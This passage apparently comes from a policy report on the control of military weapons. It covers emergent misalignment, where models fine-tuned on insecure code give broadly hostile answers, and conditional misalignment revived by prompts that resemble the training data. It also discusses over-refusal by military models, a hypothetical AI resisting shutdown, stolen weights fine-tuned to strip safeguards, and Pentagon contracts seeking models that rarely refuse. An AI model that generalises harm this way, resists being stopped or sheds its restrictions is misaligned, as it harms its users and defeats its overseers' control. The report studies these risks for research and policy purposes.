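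Because of the checks in Stuxnet's code, the copies that escaped did no known physical damage elsewhere. Its builders could control what the worm damaged but not where it spread. They had evidently foreseen that they might be unable to recall it, and had tried to limit the consequences. But the escaped copies let outsiders study the worm, and the checks could not stop them from reusing its methods.

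EternalBlue shows what can happen when others obtain a weapon without its owner's precautions. It was an exploit, a program that breaks into computers through a software flaw, in this case one in how Windows computers shared files. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had used it for more than five years. Some officials had thought the flaw so dangerous that they discussed telling Microsoft, but the agency kept the exploit because it produced so much intelligence.

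Then somebody stole it. The NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a repair in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Many organisations had not yet installed the repair. Two attacks followed:

- **WannaCry**, in May, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Cyence, a company that models risk for insurers, estimated the losses at $4 billion, and the British health department put the cost to the National Health Service in England at £92 million. A young researcher halted the worm by registering a web address that he had found in its code.
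- **NotPetya**, in June, destroyed data while pretending to demand a ransom. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence, which had hidden it in an update to Ukrainian tax software. It spread to the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. Tom Bossert, who had been President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired* a White House estimate of more than $10 billion. American prosecutors later put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion.

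These estimates are rough, and EternalBlue does not account for all of the damage, because NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it reach patched computers. But the theft of EternalBlue turned a weapon that the NSA had aimed at chosen targets into part of two indiscriminate ones, WannaCry and NotPetya. The infection at Rosneft suggests that NotPetya's makers could not fully control it either, though nobody outside Russia knows how much they cared about that.

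### When states accept poor control

The table compares the seven cases on two points that could explain the decisions. The entries under "who might suffer" are inferences from the record, unless an official stated them.

| Weapon | Easier to control, and available | Who might suffer if control failed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| American germ weapons | Nuclear weapons | People anywhere, as Nixon said | Gave them up |
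| Soviet germ weapons | Nuclear weapons | Mostly foreigners, if precautions held | Expanded them |
| Perimeter | Leaders deciding on a warning | Everyone | Built it, with officers |
| Stuxnet | Perhaps nothing short of bombing | Few people outside Natanz | Built it |
| EternalBlue | Nothing as productive | Anyone who used Windows | Kept it |
| Sundial and Gnomon | Smaller hydrogen bombs | Everyone | Did not build them |
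| Cobalt bombs | Ordinary nuclear weapons | Everyone | Did not build them |

States refused weapons that would endanger their owners even when they worked as designed, provided that something else could do the job. They were much more willing to accept weapons that would endanger their owners only if something went wrong. Anthrax behind a filter, an exploit on a secure server and a retaliation system with reliable sensors all looked controllable, but each depended on a precaution that could fail. The control argument predicts the refusals well but predicts decisions about the second kind of weapon less well, because a commander who wants control may think he already has it.

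The two germ programmes suggest that it also matters who can object. Nixon's review involved several agencies, and a critical public was watching. Teller had to persuade a committee that did not depend on his laboratory. In Moscow the germ programme's promoters were also its experts, and secrecy kept most other officials from knowing about it. Fear of a rival further weakened objections, both in Moscow and in Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb.

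The push for such weapons often came from outside the armed forces. Ovchinnikov and Teller each had a laboratory or a field of science to protect, and each offered the state a weapon it had not ordered. Ambitious suppliers can create military demand by describing what a rival may be about to do.

### From anthrax and exploits to AI

A deliberately harmful AI would probably resemble EternalBlue more than Sundial. Someone could steal the AI by copying the file that contains its weights, which is impossible with a 10,000-megaton bomb. An armed force would find the system useful every day, have no equally good substitute, and have some reason to believe that its own networks were safe. The NSA kept EternalBlue under the same conditions.

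Every copy also adds a chance of theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each site holding a model has a 1 per cent chance a year of having it stolen. A single site then has about a 5 per cent chance of a theft within five years. If the army distributes the model to 50 bases, the chance of at least one theft in the same period rises to 92 per cent. Meselson's argument applies here too, since the state that pays to develop such a system may be paying for its enemies' copies.

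A model's safeguards may not survive its theft. Stuxnet's checks kept working outside Natanz because they were part of the code and nobody had altered the escaped copies. Someone who steals a model could fine-tune it to remove a restriction on targets as easily as to stop it refusing requests. North Korea and Russia similarly repurposed a stolen exploit when they built EternalBlue into their own worms.

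In some respects AI should be easier to contain. A germ needs only a host, but the most capable models need expensive chips, and a small group of thieves might not have enough of them. But while Microsoft could repair the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, no single repair would disarm a stolen model that can look for new flaws.

A misaligned AI might resist its owner's attempts to stop it, which is the danger that matters most to Soares and to Yampolskiy in his later work. None of these weapons did so; a missing filter caused the failure at Sverdlovsk, a thief caused the one at the NSA, and a laptop caused the one at Natanz. History therefore cannot show whether officers would recognise such resistance in time, though it does suggest that they would be slow to recognise it in a system that had served them well for five years.

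Better evidence could come from several sources. The Russian military archives would show whether the General Staff discussed contagion and accidents before 1972. If procurement records showed that a large army had cancelled a useful AI weapon because testers could not reliably stop it, the control argument would have its first clear example of a military giving up a useful weapon. A contract that dropped the recall requirement to defeat jamming would be strong evidence against that argument. If thieves took the weights of a military model, investigators could find out how long its restrictions lasted.

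## Does training a model to do harm on command make it harmful in general?

An army that fine-tunes a model to pick targets or break into networks wants it to do harm in those tasks and behave normally everywhere else. If the harmful behavior spreads beyond those tasks, the model might also lie to its operators or give the army's own soldiers dangerous advice. Something like Yampolskiy's worst case could then come about without anybody asking for it. Since 2025, researchers have been testing how far harmful behavior spreads after this kind of training, mostly with chatbots and with harms much milder than killing.

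### Insecure code and unrelated questions

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes an effect the team first reported in February 2025 and named emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each, a user asked for ordinary code, and the example answer contained a security flaw without any comment or warning. On new tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, while the original model rarely did.

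They then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored the answers for harmfulness, and the team discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time and the original model never did. Nothing in the training examples resembled these answers, which included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a killer.

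The 20 per cent figure is probably too high as a general estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team chose the eight questions after seeing that they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. But the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time.

Betley and colleagues also warn that their test questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice, and they describe the bad behaviour as diffuse and without a goal. The malevolent AI that Pistono and Yampolskiy imagined hides behind companies and works patiently towards power. A model that praises Nazis in one answer and recommends a poisonous dose of old medicine in the next has no such aim, though it would still be dangerous to connect it to a missile battery.

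### The control experiments

Betley and colleagues also trained three other models for comparison. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests instead of refusing them. The third learned from the same insecure code, but in its training data the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. None of the three showed similar misalignment.

The teaching experiment is the most informative because the model's example answers were identical to those in the original experiment, so the code alone can't explain why the harm spread. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers does. A programmer who slips a flaw into a stranger's software betrays him, but not a teacher who asked for the same flaw.

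Military training would usually look more like the teaching version. A soldier who asks a model to find an enemy gun gets what he asked for, his officers tell the model that the task is lawful, and the harm falls on someone else. The model trained to comply with harmful requests is an even closer match, because it helps its user hurt others. That model stopped refusing but did not become broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code model usually still refused openly harmful requests but gave vicious answers to innocent ones. Whether a model refuses harmful requests therefore seems largely separate from whether it is well disposed towards people.

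Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse less and accidentally gets one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. They did not test this, and Betley's experiment is evidence against it, at least for training that only reduces refusals.

Some military tasks come much closer to betrayal. To train a model to plant flaws in an enemy's software, an intelligence service would need examples a lot like Betley's, and training a model to write forged news means training it to deceive its readers. For these tasks, it matters a great deal whether the permission given in training stops harmful behaviour from spreading to other tasks.

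### Why bad behaviour spreads

A model is pre-trained on text by all sorts of people, so it can imitate a careful nurse or a swindler. Fine-tuning it on sabotage may strengthen its imitation of the kind of character who would commit sabotage, and who has other bad habits too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, supports this idea. According to Betley and colleagues, the researchers identified patterns of activity inside the network and found that training on insecure code strengthened one they called a "toxic persona", which then became active on questions unrelated to code.

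It is less obvious why the model doesn't learn to write bad code without changing the rest of its behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work which found that different kinds of harmful fine-tuning converge on a shared internal representation of general misalignment. This broad solution fits the training examples better than a narrow one and is more stable. Training therefore tends to reach general misalignment first, much as a student who has to memorise fifty rude replies may find it easier to learn to be rude.

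*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested the role of character without any fine-tuning. The experimenters put the same harmful answers into a model's prompt either as its own earlier behaviour for it to continue or as evidence about somebody else. Presenting them as the model's own behaviour raised broad misalignment by 30.0 percentage points for bad financial advice and 31.6 points for bad sports advice. If fine-tuning works similarly, a manual that describes ambushes should be safer training material than thousands of examples in which the model itself plans one, though a model built as a weapon has to learn from such examples.

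Starting with a well-behaved model does not seem to prevent the harmful behavior from spreading. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers pre-trained a model on extra text about AI that behaves well. It was less misaligned than others at first, but all four models in the study became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three sets of harmful advice. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the better aligned a model was initially, the more its alignment tended to decline, though they acknowledge that such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

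### Larger models and longer training

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest of these studies. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models of 4 billion to 671 billion weights separately on secure and insecure code, and repeated the training with a different random starting point. They had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences three times. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The largest model wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

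A model counted as misaligned only if its insecure version did significantly worse than its secure version, since any fine-tuning can damage a model's behaviour a little. By this standard, only 2 of the 12 models became misaligned both times, and each had more than 200 billion weights. Three others became misaligned once. Across these models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, so size accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation. This is a problem for armed forces that want frontier models, which are likely to be among the largest.

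In the same study, Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that the last copy not yet measurably misaligned had, on average, already learned 93 per cent of the task. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided the effect while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. They could not save copies of GPT-4o, but training it with much smaller adjustments removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of its performance.

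Betley and colleagues had also examined training step by step, in a model with 32 billion weights, and concluded that stopping early would probably not work because skill and misalignment were too closely connected. The two teams used different models and measured misalignment differently, so both may be right about what they tested.

The medical version of Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment is more worrying for weapons. When they trained the models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned, including the smallest. The effect appeared after 38.6 per cent of the training on average, and no model could be stopped early enough to avoid it while keeping 90 per cent of the skill. They think this is because reckless medical advice is close in meaning to the questions about harm and safety they used as a test. By that reasoning, training a model to injure people would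 be closer to the medical case than to the coding one. However, a military model's training examples would include permission, which the medical examples lacked.

### When the harmful task is permitted

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) turns the idea behind the teaching experiment into a safety technique. During fine-tuning, the researchers put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the harmful examples, and they removed it afterwards. The model could then learn the bad behaviour as a response to the instruction, making its general character less likely to change. Adding this one sentence substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a fall in misalignment from about 20 to about 3 per cent for a small version of GPT-4.1.

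*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tried something similar on its own models. Researchers told the models that cheating was allowed while training them in an environment where they learned to cheat on coding tasks. This reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has started to use the technique in training Claude.

So far this is encouraging for an army that tells its model the task is lawful. But Dubiński and colleagues then went back to the teaching experiment and asked the test questions in a new way. They surrounded each question with phrases like those in the training examples, saying that the user was preparing materials for a class and that the purpose was legitimate. GPT-4.1 had been almost perfectly behaved on the plain questions. With the teaching phrases added, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned.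 They call this conditional misalignment, and found it after other remedies as well:

| Fine-tuning | Model | Plain questions | Questions that resemble the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Insecure code, requested for teaching | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.3% |
| One-fifth insecure code, the rest harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
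| One-fifth insecure code, the rest harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |

A model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers however the questions were phrased, so the phrases did not cause the bad answers by themselves. The misalignment was also as broad as before. When asked about gender roles in the same teaching language, a model trained to write flawed code for a teacher said that women belong in the kitchen.

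The last three rows also make some of the earlier findings less reassuring. The OpenAI study found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the effect after training on insecure code. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five ways of preventing the effect during training and got the best overall results by mixing in carefully chosen general examples. These remedies do reduce misalignment, but testers who ask only plain questions may miss some of what remains.

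It is hard to guess which words will bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction also gave misaligned answers when told to be truth-seeking or honest. In another experiment, an instruction that meant the opposite of the training instruction triggered the unwanted behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts that put the network into an internal state close to its state during training tend to bring back more of the suppressed behaviour, and this similarity predicts the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording does.

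Conditional misalignment may rarely cause trouble in a chatbot, since few users write like the training examples. A military model would receive orders resembling its training examples every day. If those examples all include statements that a commander has approved the target and that the operation is lawful, real orders will include them too. The wording that kept the model well behaved in the laboratory could then trigger misaligned behaviour on a mission. A headquarters that tested the model with ordinary questions would not detect the problem.

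The size of this risk is unknown. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect after the teaching examples, and some ways of training reduce it. When models were trained to answer trivia questions falsely, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6 per cent of the time under the training instruction if another model had written the examples, and 11.6 per cent if it had written them itself. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1 per cent when the examples included written reasoning, compared with 18.4 per cent in a similar experiment without it. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that permission works better when the task is less strongly associated with wickedness. Cheating on a coding test is a mild offence compared with killing, but the books and articles in a model's pre-training data also describe many soldiers who kill on orders and are decent to everyone else.

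Even if telling a model that an operation is lawful completely prevents the training from making the model harmful in general, the model still cannot verify that statement just by reading it. A general planning a coup could therefore attach the same statement to his orders.

### Models that refuse less

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a real military model. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes such models and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might ask and that a model was likely to refuse. The company put them to 31 public models and 3 military ones. The public models refused up to 98.2 per cent of the questions outright.

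EdgeRunner's own model, already fine-tuned for military work, answered only 3.0 per cent of the questions. It had kept nearly all the refusals of the OpenAI model it was based on, so military fine-tuning does not necessarily remove refusals. The company then altered the model specifically to refuse less. The share it answered rose to 69.5 per cent, while its scores on other military tasks fell by 2 per cent on average. Raising the share above 90 per cent lowered those scores much more, by 14 per cent in one version.

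FitzGerald and colleagues report how often the altered model refused, how much it knew about military subjects and how well it did on general tests, but not whether it became more hostile or deceptive on unrelated questions. Nobody appears to have published a study that measures general misalignment in a model fine-tuned for military use, even though defence customers now ask for models that refuse as little as possible.

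One of their results could be a faint warning that the model became more harmful in general. The altered model scored 13 per cent lower than before on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, while its arithmetic hardly changed. Models fine-tuned on insecure code often do worse on TruthfulQA too. But a lower score can also mean that the alteration damaged the model. When FitzGerald and colleagues read the mistakes of more heavily altered versions, they found no clear pattern, only reasoning that was wrong more often, which seems more like damage than a general tendency to do harm.

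They would prefer to build a military model that never learns to refuse military questions but keeps other safety behaviour that doesn't hinder soldiers. The OpenAI study included "helpful-only" models, which developers train to assist without the usual refusal training. These became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice, and Betley and colleagues report that the effect was stronger than in safety-trained models. A model without refusals may therefore be harmless in itself but more likely to become misaligned when an army trains it further.

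### A drug-design program in reverse

A very small change can make a useful AI system harmful, even one that is not a chatbot. Urbina and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, describe an experiment with a program their company used to design medicines. The program proposed molecules and scored them, normally giving lower scores to those it predicted would be poisonous. The researchers reversed this part of the scoring to favor poisonous molecules, and in less than six hours the program produced 40,000 candidates that met their threshold.

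This is almost exactly Yampolskiy's hypothetical cancer program, in which somebody changes a plus sign to a minus. The candidates were only computer predictions. Nobody made or tested them, and making a chemical weapon takes materials, skill and equipment that a program does not supply. Still, the people who changed the program needed neither new data nor a large budget, because they could find poisons using the same knowledge that had helped them avoid them.

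The program is not evidence that harmful training turns a system against its makers. It did exactly what its operators asked. It did not hold conversations, so it could not lie to anyone, and it had no character for the training to corrupt. Restoring the original score would have made it useful again. Many of the weapons that armies want, such as software that recognises tanks in a picture, are more like this program than like GPT-4o. They are dangerous because of how their owners use them and the errors they make. Emergent misalignment is mainly a concern about general-purpose language models, which armed forces want because one model can plan, write, advise and act.

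### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would take several large open-weight models, including some with more than 200 billion weights, and fine-tune separate copies of each on different examples:

- military tasks such as choosing targets in a simulation, where a user gives the order and states that it is lawful;
- the same tasks and answers, with no order and no mention of the law;
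- military tasks that hurt nobody, such as planning the delivery of food and fuel;
- requests that the original model would have refused, with no military training.

Some copies trained on lawful orders should also be trained on orders the model ought to decline and orders to stop an attack, since a real army would presumably want it to learn both. Comparing them with copies trained without such orders would show whether training in restraint limits the spread of harmful behavior to other situations.

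The testers would then ask every copy the same unrelated questions, once in plain language and once in the language of military orders. They would also put each copy in charge of a simulated mission to see whether it stops when recalled, reports its mistakes and protects its own side. Chat alone would not be enough because, as Dubiński and colleagues recount, safety training in Anthropic's experiments made models behave well in conversation but left up to 70 per cent of the misalignment on tasks that required action.

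*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a study of eight open-weight models and thirteen sets of training examples, shows why a single percentage would not establish much either. The measured rate depends on which judge is used and what cutoff it applies, and it can be hard to distinguish a misaligned model from one that fine-tuning has made less capable. Fine-tuned models with the same score on Betley's eight questions can also misbehave in quite different ways. The testers would therefore need several judges and separate tests of ability.

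They would also need a lot of answers. Asking Betley's eight questions 100 times each gives 800 answers. If none is misaligned, the true rate of misaligned answers could still be almost 0.4 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 clean answers in each setting. Even at that rate, a model that makes 500 decisions a day could make a bad one every two days.

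If the copies trained on lawful orders behaved as well as those trained on deliveries in every setting, commanders could reasonably expect a model trained this way to do harm only when ordered to. If they misbehaved only when the questions used military language, armies would have to test their models with the wording of real orders, and a clean result from a civilian laboratory would mean little. If they lied or ignored recall orders in every setting, that would be the first direct evidence that armies could accidentally create a model that is hostile in general. A defence ministry could run the experiment on its own training examples and publish the rates of misbehaviour while keeping the examples and models secret.

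## What the Pentagon has asked AI developers to supply

A defence ministry that finds a commercial model too restrictive can ask the developer to change the usage policy, the model's training, or both. The Pentagon has pressed American developers for both kinds of change since autumn 2025. The public record is unusually full for a military purchase because Anthropic sued the government and journalists sued for the release of the contracts.

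### The contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

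Anthropic already had a closer relationship with the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its public one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, so Anthropic was willing to let the military do some deliberate harm. Anthropic had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon still gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

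Anthropic had little power to enforce the two prohibitions. The public version of Claude has software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes block it. In Claude Gov, the equivalent software only recorded risk scores, and Anthropic could not see those scores or what officers asked the model to do. The California court therefore called the military usage policy a purely contractual limit.

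### The memorandum of January 2026

In a memorandum issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth of the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". He named seven projects, each required to give a first demonstration within six months. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Another, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". GenAI.mil gives three million soldiers and civilian staff access to leading commercial models.

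Four of Hegseth's instructions bear directly on the companies that supply these models:

- The Pentagon must be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and it will treat this as a primary criterion when it buys.
- Every contract for AI services must include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, which meant by 8 July 2026.
- The department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".
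- It must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers.

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define "alignment." Elsewhere in the memorandum, he used "aligned" and "aligns" to mean agreement with government policy, so he may only have meant that officials need not all agree before they act. If he meant the alignment of AI systems, this is close to the choice that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside feared, in which a leader fields a system that may not do what he intends, because he is more afraid of delay.

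Most of the memorandum supports the worry about haste, whichever meaning he had in mind. Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and he used the phrase "AI arms race", which Scharre has spent years arguing against. He told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He also set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

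### Two exceptions

The Pentagon began asking for unrestricted use before Hegseth wrote his memorandum. In the autumn of 2025 it told Anthropic that it would add Claude to GenAI.mil only if the company dropped all its usage restrictions and accepted a clause allowing "all lawful uses".

Google and xAI accepted the clause. Albergotti reports, citing unnamed people who knew of the talks, that both companies also removed some model-level restrictions. He does not identify the restrictions, and neither company immediately responded to his questions. If the report is right, removing the restrictions matters more than accepting the clause, because it changed how the models behave.

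Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about these two by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, from December 2025 to March 2026. On weapons, he said that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake might be. On surveillance, he said that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

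Amodei presented both limits, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, as based on knowledge of how the models fail, not as a judgement on military operations. In court, Anthropic also said that dropping them would "contradict our deeply held values". The disagreement might therefore continue even if the models improve, because a more reliable model would resolve the technical objection to autonomous weapons but not a moral objection to mass surveillance.

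The Pentagon's main objection to the exceptions was that, in Hegseth's view, they would give Anthropic a veto over operational decisions that belong to the president and his commanders. Michael added a practical objection. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their limits, but that officers would have to call the company in real time to ask for one. A ship's crew with ten seconds to stop a missile could not make such a call. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

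Michael's third reason was that he distrusted Anthropic. An Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation, and Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might interfere with a later operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the earlier one.

The Pentagon may not have wanted to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If he was right, the two sides mostly disagreed about who could forbid these uses.

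That is still a serious disagreement. "Mass surveillance" has no sharp boundary, and a supplier that read the term broadly could object to a lawful operation after officers had come to depend on its model. But a legal limit protects people only as well as the government's lawyers interpret it. The contract term "any lawful use" would give a supplier no ground to object if those lawyers were wrong, or if a president told them what to conclude.

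### The threat and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government does not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

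Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

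Losing the Pentagon contract alone would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million, but the company told the court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the designation meant for them. The government's leverage therefore came more from its power to frighten the company's other customers than from the contract itself.

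### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI had joined GenAI.mil earlier in February. It accepted the "all lawful uses" clause. According to Albergotti, however, it supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its ordinary guardrails, so the model could still refuse requests that the contract allowed.

On 27 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a further agreement, this time for the Pentagon's classified networks. Fortune (2026) noted that he had publicly backed Anthropic's stand hours earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reports that the limits he described were a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems". OpenAI claimed that the deal had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI work, including Anthropic's.

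Tom's Hardware called the conditions functionally identical to those the Pentagon had just refused Anthropic, but they look weaker on weapons. A commander who launches a swarm of 1,000 drones is responsible for the attack even if nobody approves the individual strikes, so a rule requiring human responsibility might permit an autonomous weapon that Anthropic's rule would have excluded. Tom's Hardware also reported that OpenAI's models would run only in the cloud, not on board aircraft or drones. A model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to drones by radio.

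The surveillance terms changed within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman asked Michael to rework the contract after critics questioned whether it protected civil liberties. The new text prohibits intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" would let the military collect the data anyway and then apologise for a mistake. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said OpenAI could settle these doubts only by releasing the contract, which it has not done in full.

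### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 a contract document surfaced that went beyond usage policy to address how the model itself behaves. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003, which the Pentagon had released in the lawsuit over its AI contracts. OpenAI's deliverables included tested and refined "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

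Both parties deny agreeing to this. OpenAI said that the document seemed to be an early Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had removed it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

Some evidence suggests that the document with the clause was final. The Intercept asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version of P00003. When reporters asked whether the document with the clause was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer. Days later, the lawyer said that it was not the final version and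 that the correct one would follow, without saying when.

The confirmation does not prove that OpenAI signed the clause, because an official could have released the wrong file and a lawyer could have trusted the official. The contract of 27 February could settle the question. It has a section on mission models with the same heading, but the government has blacked out all the text beneath it. The Intercept has a separate copyright suit against OpenAI, which is a reason to rely on the documents more than on the article's tone.

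The request itself is fairly well established despite the denials, because OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the language. The disagreement is about whether the company accepted it.

The Pentagon's intentions for these models are less clear. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thinks that "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguards. It could also mean only that the models should answer ordinary military questions. In EdgeRunner AI's tests, some public models refused nearly all of the questions veterans had written, and the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for an air strike. An officer would reasonably want a model that can discuss an ambush.

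The clause is flawed because a refusal rate counts refusing to explain how a mortar works the same as refusing to help fire on a crowd of protesters. Under the definition alone, a developer who had to minimise refusals would have no reason to keep the second one. A better clause would list the lawful tasks that the model must perform and the unlawful ones that it must still decline, with a separate target for each.

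### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws against it. The courts reached opposite results, though they considered slightly different legal questions.

| | District court, California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
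| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the risk require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no hearing beforehand | Yes, it had prompt notice and a chance to object |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon systems and contract work stands |

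Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function ..." a national-security system. Congress passed the law in 2010 with attacks on military networks in mind. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, held that a company that openly insists on limits in a contract does not fit this definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and the Fifth Amendment by acting without giving it a chance to respond. She had already suspended the measures in March.

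The government gave Judge Lin little evidence. Its whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. But Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Officials were also discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and that is hard to explain if they thought the company was a saboteur. She stressed that the Pentagon remains free to buy its AI from another supplier.

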